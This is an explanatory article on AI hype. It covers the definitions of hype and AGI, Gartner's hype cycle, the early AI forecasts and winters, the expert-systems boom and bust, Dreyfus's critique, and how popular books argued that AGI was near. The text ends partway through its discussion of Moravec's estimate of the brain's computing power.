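# AI hype cycles and popular books on imminent AGI

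## What are hype, a hype cycle and AGI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as using language, planning a route or recognising a face. The field took its name from a workshop in 1956. Within about ten years, some of its founders were forecasting machines that would match people at all kinds of tasks. Similar forecasts have come and gone ever since, and they have helped to raise money. When the machines fell short, funders sometimes withdrew, and researchers call those slumps AI winters. Forecasters now usually call the machine they predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most or all mental tasks. Popular books on AGI, and the long essays and imagined histories of the future that circulate with them, bring these forecasts to people who don't read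 technical papers.

Critics often call these works hype. But "hype" and "AGI" each have several meanings, so two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether talk of AGI is hype.

### Hype, error, lying and optimism

In early twentieth-century American slang, hype meant cheating. It later came to mean excessive publicity, though the word still hints at deception. For judging forecasts, the most useful definition of hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence for it and attracts attention, money or support.

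Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, sets a stricter standard, under which any claim about what an AI system can do is hype unless sound experiments or mathematical theory support it. The experiments must be reproducible, the results must hold outside the original setting, and the description must match what the researchers measured. For example, a developer who announces that a model "understands language" because it did well on a multiple-choice exam has gone beyond the result. The standard works well for claims about present systems but badly for forecasts, which can't yet be tested by experiment, so a careful forecast would fail along with a careless one. Forecasts can still have better or worse grounds, such as a long trend or a record of earlier forecasts, and readers have to weigh them.

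Self-driving cars show that a claim can be hype when it is made and still come true later. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving as almost a solved problem. Two years later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the industry could realise the vision "right now". Neither had a car that could drive itself anywhere without help. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry passengers in several cities, but the two statements described the state of the technology in 2015 and 2017.

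People can be wrong about AI without exaggerating. BERT, a language model from Google, once scored well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao, whose 2019 study Thais cites, traced the score to accidental statistical cues in the test questions. Anyone who had taken it as a sign of reasoning had made an honest mistake about what the test measured. Lying requires knowing that a claim is false. The Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to put inflated results in its marketing. Most hype falls somewhere between error and lying, since the people who spread it may believe their claims without having checked them.

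Even extreme optimism can also be justified. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He predicted that it would keep doubling for another ten years and reach about 65,000. That number was startling at the time, but it turned out to be about right. Moore based his prediction on data and a rule for extending it, and he gave a date by which anyone could check it.

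Those features bring Moore's claim close to a forecast in the strict sense, which is a statement about the future with a date and a probability, definite enough to be checked. Moore gave no probability. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its authors may not even consider the most likely one. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Readers who mistake a scenario for a forecast will overestimate how likely it is, and critics who call it refuted because one detail failed are also treating it as a forecast.

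The word "AI" also causes confusion because it covers many different kinds of system. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a report chapter chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, borrows a comparison from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They imagine a language whose only noun for bicycles, container ships and rockets is "vehicle". Almost anything a speaker said about "vehicles" would be true of only a few of them. People talk about AI in much the same way, and they easily assume that a result from one kind of system applies to all of them.

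### Gartner's curve

A hype cycle is a rise of expectations followed by disappointment and sometimes by recovery. It is also the name of a chart that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995, soon after joining the firm. Time runs along the bottom and expectations run up the side. A single line shoots up, falls steeply, then climbs more gently and levels off. Fenn, who drew on John Bunyan's religious allegory *The Pilgrim's Progress* for the names of the stages, divided the line into five:

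1. *Innovation trigger* (at first "technology trigger"). A breakthrough or an early demonstration attracts the press. Often there is nothing yet to buy.
2. *Peak of inflated expectations.* Publicity produces some success stories and a larger number of failures. A few companies buy in, while most hold back.
3. *Trough of disillusionment.* Trials disappoint and interest drains away. Some suppliers fail, and investors stay only with those that improve the product.
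4. *Slope of enlightenment.* Users work out what the technology is good for, and suppliers bring out second and third versions.
5. *Plateau of productivity.* Mainstream buyers adopt it, and its benefits are plain.

The line joins two older shapes, a bell curve of enthusiasm on the left and an S-curve on the right. The S-curve is the standard picture of how a technology improves or spreads, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Shi and Herniman (2023) point out in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* that an adoption curve counts actual users, so it is of little use before there are any. Most of the rise and fall on Fenn's chart happens in that earlier period, when people have only expectations to go on, which is why the chart appealed to managers who had to decide early.

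For each new edition, Gartner's analysts place each technology as a dot on the line. They use collective judgement rather than a formula, debating the positions after looking at sales forecasts, briefings from suppliers, conversations with clients and search trends. One analyst recalled that as many as 400 people could take part in negotiating the dots on a single chart.

Two reviews have questioned whether real technologies follow Gartner's curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They therefore suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of a technology's life cycle, without necessarily keeping Gartner's model. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of charts in Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from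 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* and judged that the predictions had held up "Not that well". He found that few technologies had travelled the whole curve, and that most of the important ones were missing from the charts in their early years.

*The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use. Many others spread without following this path. Of the technologies that do fall into the trough, it estimated that about six in ten never recover. The hype cycle chart shows every technology recovering, so an investor who relied on it and bought into every technology in the trough would be wrong more often than right.

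Gartner's hype cycle can miss a major technology. It gave no early warning of the smartphone, one of the largest changes in consumer technology of its time, though accounts differ on what happened. According to the critic David Gerard, the smartphone first appeared on a Gartner chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, with no sign that it had passed through a peak. A Gartner analyst has said that the firm at first dismissed the smartphone and left it off the chart.

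Some evidence supports the pattern. Shi and Herniman describe a 2012 study by Alkemade and Suurs, which analysed several thousand public statements of expectations about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies it followed. *Modeling Hype*, a simulation study, takes the evidence to be mixed and tests whether feedback could generate the curve. In the model, the media amplify expectations, expectations affect adoption, and adoption affects how much developers reinvest. Early runs produce an overshoot. A simulation like this shows that a mechanism could work, but not how often it does.

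Part of the disagreement comes from the vertical axis, which Gartner has labelled "expectations" in some versions and "visibility" in others. Researchers have used patents, press coverage or internet searches as proxies for it, and a technology can peak on one measure while climbing steadily on another. The chart is hard to confirm and nearly impossible to refute because there is no agreed quantity on the vertical axis and there are no dates on the horizontal one.

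Gartner's chart has lasted partly because a dot on the curve sets no deadline that a technology could miss. Analysts told interviewers that when they have placed a dot too far along, they wait for the market to catch up, because moving it back would mean admitting a mistake ("We never go backwards", one said, though Gartner did move two AI technologies backwards in 2024). They also drop technologies from the chart after a few years, including the ones that failed. Fenn explains the chart's appeal by saying that "the shape just resonates", and most people can think of a gadget that disappointed them and later became useful. Managers can use the chart to justify either waiting or acting, in words their colleagues already know. Specialists use it too, and Brooks presents seventy years of AI as having followed Gartner's general pattern.

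The chart is still in commercial use. With the AI edition of October 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. The firm also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. This forecast gives a number and a date, so readers can check it in 2028, which they can't do with a dot's position on the chart.

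### How a promise can help to fulfil itself

So far we have treated hype as a description that can be compared with the facts. Sociologists of expectations, who study how visions of the future affect science and industry, treat it as a kind of action. They are interested in what happens after somebody makes a promise, whether or not the promise was well founded.

In the sequence they describe, inventors begin by talking about what a new technology will become, because it performs poorly early on and nobody would fund it on present results. If enough people repeat the promise, it becomes a common point of reference that laboratories, suppliers and investors who have never met can plan around. Funders then allow the work a protected space, in which they tolerate slow progress for the sake of later results. The people who made the promise also come under pressure to keep it. Harro van Lente,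 one of the founders of the field, called this the promise-requirement cycle. Once sponsors have accepted that something can be done, they expect it to be done, and the hope becomes a target with a budget and a schedule. A rival company that privately doubts the promise may still invest, because it expects its competitors to.

Sociologists call an expectation performative when it changes behaviour and so helps to bring about, or prevent, the thing it describes. Moore's prediction is the classic case. It began as an observation about a trend, but chipmakers and the firms that built their equipment came to plan their products around continued doubling, and each had to keep pace because it assumed the others would. The prediction held for decades, partly because the physics allowed it and partly because the industry organised itself to keep it true. Gartner's chart also affects behaviour to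 some degree. One analyst said that large American banks spent their innovation budgets partly according to what they saw on it, and others noticed suppliers changing their plans to suit their place on the curve.

AI researchers report something similar in their own field. In the survey that accompanies the chapter by Brooks, 79% of those who answered the questions on hype disagreed that public perception of AI matches reality, and 74% thought that hype was steering the direction of research. Only about a third of the survey's respondents chose to answer these questions, and people annoyed by hype were probably the most likely to do so, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession. They do show that many researchers think hype influences research.

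Early work in the field tended to study promises that succeeded, which made expectations look more powerful than they are. Money can pay for more attempts at a problem without making it solvable. Shi and Herniman, reviewing research by Kornelia Konrad, note that expectations can also collapse when projects disappoint, a competing technology looks better or financial markets decline.

Vagueness can help a promise survive a disappointment. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts narrowly defined technologies such as insulin, where failure is hard to disguise, with open-ended ones, where promoters can revise the promise after a disappointment. The paper treats AGI as the extreme case and calls it "deep hype", a promise so distant and loosely defined that nobody can check it in the present. This criticism is fair to make of anyone who forecasts AGI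 without defining it, but several of the people most closely involved have offered definitions.

### What counts as AGI

Thais observes that AGI has no agreed scientific definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must work largely without supervision and do better than people, not merely as well, at most work that has economic value. The definition leaves out curiosity and friendship except where people pay for them. An economist could in principle test whether systems meet it by comparing people and machines job by job.

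Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and leads the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has a less demanding definition. He defines "Minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental task that people can typically do. An ordinary person could not have discovered general relativity, so a Minimal AGI does not need to be capable of that either. Legg uses "full AGI" for a system that also matches what exceptional people achieve.

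These definitions lead to different judgments of Anthropic's Claude as it stood in late 2026. Claude can discuss nearly any subject. Working as an agent, it often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it has found proofs that had long eluded mathematicians. AGI looks near on Legg's definition, and some people would say it is here. Claude knows far more than a typical person, and the case against it rests on whatever ordinary mental tasks it still cannot do reliably. AGI looks further off on Hassabis's definition. Proving a conjecture that somebody else has stated is a great feat, but Einstein also had to find the right question, and admirers of Claude would need to show that it can do the same. AGI may be more distant still on a literal reading of OpenAI's charter, because a great deal of valuable work is physical, such as nursing, cooking, building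 and repairing, and Claude has no body to do it with. If only work done at a computer counts, AGI looks much closer, and the remaining question is how much supervision Claude needs.

These verdicts on Claude differ only because the definitions of AGI differ. Two experts whose dates for AGI are twenty years apart may therefore expect exactly the same machines in the same years. A promoter can also mislead people by raising money on the strongest definition and later announcing success on the weakest.

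### The AI effect

Definitions of intelligence also shift over time, and they have tended to exclude what machines can already do. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess had long been a standard example of a game that demands intelligence, but critics replied that Deep Blue had merely searched through enormous numbers of positions, and many people stopped regarding chess as a test of intelligence. Reading printed text and transcribing speech likewise went from central problems of AI to ordinary features of office software. A well-known joke, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that solved problems stop counting as AI, leaving the field with only the unsolved ones, and others call this the AI effect.

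Researchers who tell the joke are usually complaining that critics move the goalposts, and sometimes they are right. But people also learn from these episodes. Before 1997, people could reasonably suppose that a machine able to beat Kasparov would need broad intelligence that it could apply to other tasks. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that the game did not require such intelligence, and people had good reason to change their minds about chess. Such a change is harder to defend when a critic cannot say what the machine still lacks or name a task that would reveal it. People now call language models mere statistics, much as they once called Deep Blue mere calculation, and one can ask them what the models lack and what task would reveal it.

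Commercial pressure can have the opposite effect on how the word is used. During the AI winters, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation with funders. Now that the term attracts customers, companies apply it to products that would once have been called plain software. The meaning of "AGI" can shift too. A sceptic can raise the standard each time a machine meets it, and a company with something to sell can lower it. Forecasters guard against both by writing down resolution criteria, the conditions that will decide whether a forecast came true, before anyone knows the result.

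## Was AI overhyped before, and what followed?

Expectations of AI have risen and fallen twice before. The first wave ran from a workshop in 1956 until about 1973, and its leaders forecast machines as capable as people. Hardly any of the people who first made such forecasts specified what would count as a correct one, but several gave dates that have long since passed. The second wave came in the early 1980s and mostly concerned business software. Funders cut back after each wave. People who doubt today's forecasts of AGI often point to this history. How much it counts against those forecasts depends on what the earlier researchers promised and why funders cut back.

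### What the founders predicted

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that machines that could think, learn and create already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He set no date for that, but he expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics would value. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess thirty years after that deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many such forecasts to their original sources and interpreted Simon as hoping for highly general AI within a few decades.

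The mathematician and codebreaker I. J. Good was more precise, guessing in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. His estimate assumed that somebody would build one within a century, which he thought likely. He believed such a machine could design a better one, and progress would then explode. In 1962 he put the explosion in 1978 and the cost at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, plus or minus ten years, so the wait he predicted had grown from 20 years to 24.

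Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. People also made bold claims about neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 1958 the US Navy promised that the perceptron, an early neural network it had funded, would lead to machines able to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious of their own existence, according to The Conversation's *We've been here before*.

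The founders had reasons for their optimism. Within a few years of starting, they had programs that could prove theorems and play draughts. Many believed that great chess relied on the same principles as all intelligent thought, so a champion chess program would be most of the way to a generally intelligent one. They also expected to learn fairly soon how people think. Critics later called the underlying mistake the first-step fallacy, the assumption that success on a simple problem is the first step along a continuous path to solving the hard one.

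Most early publications in AI gave no forecast, and the boldest researchers may not have been representative of the field. The earliest known survey, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. Computers had not reached that level by 1992 or by 2022, so the largest group was right that it would take more than 50 years. But the survey followed several disappointments, and the same people might have answered differently in 1960. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one asked them how confident they were.

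### Two misleading quotations

Two of the most famous forecasts from this period give a distorted picture of it. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser went back to the surrounding passage, in which Simon was working out what jobs people would hold in 1980, though the sentence on its own reads like a forecast of a world without jobs. Simon expected employers to divide the work by comparative advantage, giving people and machines the tasks at which each is relatively best. If a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, an employer who is short of machines should put them all on the accounts and leave the digging to people. Simon thought people would keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

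Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI. The context supports this only in part. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do all of them, but it doesn't change Simon's technical claim, which was wrong. In another passage from 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years", and that they would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes this passage in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). The famous sentence misleads readers about Simon's view of employment but accurately conveys his optimism about machines.

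The second quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation made up. Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated the robot during his visit because they were changing computers.

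Minsky recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything of the kind before 1977. Even without the *Life* article, Minsky's 1967 forecast, which he published under his own name, supports the case that he was too optimistic.

### Why the money went away

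Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian into English, to excited headlines. The system had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 selected sentences. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation because they wanted to read Soviet documents. In 1966, a committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and the government cancelled its support. Neural network research lost nearly all its funding after 1969, when Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published proofs of what the simplest networks could not do. Researchers already knew that the proofs did not apply to networks with more layers, but nobody yet knew how to train those networks.

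The decisive critic of AI in Britain was Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician and expert on fluid dynamics from outside the field. The Science Research Council had helped to set up a large AI department at Edinburgh under Donald Michie. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes how, by the early 1970s, the department's members were quarrelling over administration and computer time, Edinburgh wanted expensive American hardware, and the council worried that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised. The council asked Lighthill for an independent opinion, and he spent two months on the subject.

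In the *Lighthill Report*, Lighthill (1973) divided AI into advanced automation, the use of computers to study the brain, and the building of robots. He found respectable results in the first two, such as programs that read printed characters in advanced automation, but fewer than researchers had hoped for. The third included programs that imitated human abilities in miniature worlds, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. This work was meant to unite the field, and he found so little progress in it that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

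Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. Early programs solved problems mostly by searching through possible sequences of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible versions and a ten-step plan has ten billion. A method that works on toy blocks can therefore fail in a real warehouse, even on a computer thousands of times as fast. Lighthill observed that programs avoided this problem only when programmers built in a lot of knowledge about the specific task. He also noted that respected scientists were still writing to him to predict all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and machines that would exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check such predictions against the record of earlier ones.

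Lighthill may not have been as independent as he looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered him at the outset, and that throughout his career he had believed the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution, thought his standard for abandoning a science was too harsh. In a note in the SAILDART (1990) archive, McCarthy recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, whose own subject was turbulence, replied that it was time to give up on it. Lighthill judged the methods of 1972 well but was worse at predicting what would become possible. He called handwriting recognition "completely out of reach" and expected little of machine translation,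 but phones now commonly do both.

The British government ended its support for AI research at all but a few universities, and large-scale funding did not return until 1983. In the United States, the main funder was the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. During the 1960s it gave a few laboratories large sums without competitive review or fixed deliverables. Dependence on so few funders encouraged exaggeration. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, recalled that when money was hard to get, he and his colleagues became "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

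Some of the American cuts were a response to broken promises. DARPA's managers believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had promised them a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. The system they got understood English only if the speaker put the words in a particular order, and in 1974 they cancelled the contract, which was worth $3 million a year. Other cuts had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress came to fear that the military had too much power over university research, and they barred DARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the law to 1973 and other accounts to 1969.

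### Was there a first AI winter?

Historians disagree on when the first AI winter began. Some choose 1973, the year of Lighthill's report. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard AI textbook, date the start of the field's "dose of reality" to 1966. Nils Nilsson, a researcher who worked through the period and later wrote its history, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications had kept overall funding up.

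Haigh argues that there was no first winter. He points out that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American association of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, supposedly the depths of the winter. It was growing much faster than the association as a whole, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" was also becoming steadily more common in books. However, these figures measure interest rather than funding, and leading laboratories can lose contracts while membership grows. The evidence is consistent with a real loss of money in Britain and at a few famous American laboratories while the field as a whole grew. Haigh suggests that the loss is prominent in the field's memory because people from those laboratories went on to give the keynote speeches and write the memoirs.

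The disappointment more clearly affected what researchers were willing to predict. By the mid-1970s, most had realised how hard human-level AI would be. A later search for published forecasts, which Muehlhauser examined, found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

### The expert-systems boom

The next boom grew from a conclusion Lighthill had also reached, that a program needs plenty of knowledge about its subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford made this the basis of the expert system, a program that imitates a specialist in one narrow area. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed the specialist and wrote what they learned as a few hundred if-then rules. Separate software, called the inference engine, linked the rules to reach an answer. When the system got a test case wrong, the engineers traced the error back through the rules and asked the specialist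 what to change.

The best advertisement for expert systems was R1, also known as XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's computer order into a full manufacturing specification, sparing the company a lengthy process of review and testing. The first version had 480 rules. DEC boasted that R1 and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, though some accounts give a similar total over six years. Other companies followed, including DuPont, which had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone.

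Governments added to the boom. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum, who wrote a popular book on the subject with Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh describes how fear of Japan now led to public spending, as fear of the Soviet Union had before. American companies formed a research consortium with government backing. In 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress military applications and using self-driving vehicles as a test case. Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report.

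Simon and Minsky had forecast machines with the full range of human abilities, but most promoters of expert systems promised much less. Muehlhauser concludes that the second wave was mainly about useful, narrow products. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by comparing true machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but mostly described how hard even simple programs were to build. The three forecasts of human-level AI from these decades relied on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, and Doug Lenat's Cyc project was one of the exceptions. It aimed to write down enough common sense for a computer to learn everything else by reading, a job Lenat expected to take about 2,000 person-years.

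Experienced researchers saw trouble coming, and in 1984 they debated at the field's main American conference whether expectations had risen too high (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed R1) described a worst case five years ahead, though he did not think it likely. In it, the self-driving vehicles fail, Japan gives up, every start-up goes under, and researchers rename their projects to hide any connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

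Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried, especially about large companies, which were filling their AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups produced little, he expected the companies' presidents to complain directly to the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott disagreed. He thought customers who got a helpful system, even one less helpful than they had hoped, would become better informed and keep paying. When someone in the audience asked for successes other than R1, he named several but could not say how much money most of them saved. The following year, Mitchell (1985) warned in *AI and the Popular Press* that real but slow progress might look insignificant beside what journalists and salespeople had announced.

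The bust began around 1987 and closely followed Drew McDermott's outline. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year, most of the specialist companies failed or were sold, and the Fifth Generation project fell short of its original goals. Broken promises were only one of the causes. Several companies had sold expensive computers built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, until general-purpose workstations could do the same job for less. Federal budget cuts also hurt DARPA's programme.

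The expert systems themselves were costly to maintain. They could not learn and were unreliable on cases at the edge of their rules, so people had to keep revising them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, and few other companies could afford that. Senator adds that many systems handled too small a part of the job. A program that diagnoses diseases saves a doctor little time, because diagnosis is only a small part of the work. John McDermott had been right that buyers would become better informed, but they learned that the systems cost too much.

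The slump lasted about two decades. Haigh found that by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. Much of the research continued under other names. Database companies built rule-processing into ordinary products. Neural network researchers called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition, and today's language models come from their work.

### Dreyfus and the other early sceptics

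The best-known critic of both waves was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT. He published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965, expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and criticised expert systems in *Mind over Machine*, written with his brother, in 1986. Dreyfus rejected the belief that thinking consists of applying formal rules to symbols. Some thought does work that way, such as doing a sum step by step, but he argued that most skill does not. In his view, people recognise a face or find the right thing to say without following a rule, because their bodies, aims and culture give them a sense of the whole situation. Even explicit facts make sense only against this background of common sense. Dreyfus concluded that programmers could never write all of this background down, so adding more rules would not lead to general intelligence.

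AI researchers responded with scorn. Simon called the paper "garbage", and Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program, which beat him. Dreyfus had written that no computer could yet play decent chess, and he protested that he had never said one couldn't in the future.

Dreyfus was right about a great deal. The field's founders missed their deadlines, as he had predicted. Programmers couldn't give machines common sense, and expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 paper to be weak but judged it "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

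The success of neural networks both supports Dreyfus and counts against him. A network learns to recognise a face from examples rather than written rules, and stores what it learns across a huge number of numerical connections. This is much closer to Dreyfus's picture of skill than to Simon's. But the network runs on a digital computer, and Dreyfus often wrote as if digital computers were the obstacle. Muehlhauser points out that elsewhere in the same paper Dreyfus clarified that he meant computers programmed with the methods of the day. Read that way, his argument survives. His further claim, that expertise depends on having a body and human concerns, has held up less well, because language models have no bodies and now do expert work in programming and mathematics.

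Other sceptics' arguments varied in quality. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem about the limits of formal logic ruled out machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why the human brain should escape the same limits. In the same year Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer in which groups of components would share each function, which is a fair description of a neural network. At the same event Minsky offered to bet on what an existing IBM computer could eventually read, and Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser guesses that with less than 15 hours of study he might have believed Simon and Minsky, but after more than 40 he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

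### Do two past waves justify discounting a third?

The argument from past overhype is that experts have expected too much of AI before, and the money and excitement ran out, so those who now forecast AGI are probably making the same mistake. The Conversation suggests that many of the technology's supporters have forgotten both the earlier failures and the reasons for them.

There is too little historical evidence to support this argument. Only the first wave of hype was about human-level AI. The second shows that companies can overpay for narrow software, which is a useful warning to buyers but has little bearing on when AGI will arrive. That leaves one wave of failed forecasts, made by a small group of founders when most of the computer scientists surveyed expected a longer wait.

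The reasons for the earlier failures are more informative than their number, because anyone can check whether they still apply. The programs of the 1960s worked on toy problems but failed on real ones. Expert systems could not learn, so people had to write every rule. Neither limitation applies to language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and do real software work. Some older difficulties remain. Senator argues that a new AI technique is usually most valuable as one part of a larger system, and that companies in a boom tend to start with the technology and then look for a problem to solve with it. He thinks the present boom could end in disillusionment, a gradual return to realism, or a transformation of the world that justifies the excitement.

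Sceptics who know the history can still be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh granted that AI had repeatedly exceeded expectations since the 2010s, but he thought language models were unlikely to produce new ideas because they build text one word at a time from patterns in earlier writing. He altered a famous game-show puzzle in six ways to test ChatGPT's reasoning, and it gave the wrong advice each time. These findings were fair for the models he tried, but Claude's mathematical proofs have since answered his doubt about new ideas. His warning to investors does not depend on what the models can do. Railways and the internet both changed the world, yet many people who invested in them at the height of the excitement lost money.

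Past overhype is a good reason to give little weight to leading researchers' confidence that human-level AI is near, since Simon and Minsky were confident when it was more than half a century away. But it is not grounds for dismissing what the systems can measurably do. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion was thirty years overdue when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and the delay had no bearing on how well Deep Blue could play.

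## How do popular books argue that AGI is near?

If experts' confidence is a poor guide, a forecast of AGI should be judged by the reasons given for it. Popular writers have offered several kinds of reason over the past forty years. Some have pointed to a rival country's plans. Others have projected growth in computing power until it matched that of the human brain. Two of the best-known books mostly discuss what would happen if somebody built a machine far more capable than people, rather than when it would happen. More recent popular works include an imagined history of the next few years and a journalist's account of what people inside the AI companies believe.

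### A race with Japan

*The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book about Japan's computing project, argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, and that the first country to build machines able to reason with it would lead in every industry that used them. Japan's planners wanted computers that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, compared with perhaps 100,000 for machines of the time. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted the United States to respond with a national centre for knowledge technology.

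The only deadline in the book was Japan's own, in the early 1990s, and the planned machines were enormous expert systems rather than AGI. The book's argument made delay look dangerous. To accept it, American readers only had to believe that Japan might succeed and that coming second would be ruinous. But a rival's plan is evidence of the rival's ambition, and little evidence of whether anyone can build the machine.

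Historians give more weight to the fear of Japan than to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 book. American companies founded their research consortium in 1982, and the committee behind Britain's Alvey programme reported the same year, so neither could have been a response to the book. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of DARPA's programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman write that the Japanese threat did more to sell the programme to Congress than to inspire it. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gave politicians and journalists a readable version of a case that officials were already making.

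### Extending the trend in computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, tried to calculate when computers would match the human brain's computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988) he began with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because researchers knew roughly what it computes and how to make a computer do the same. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion calculations a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which put the brain at 10 trillion (10¹³) calculations a second. Assuming the price of computing would keep falling as it had, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

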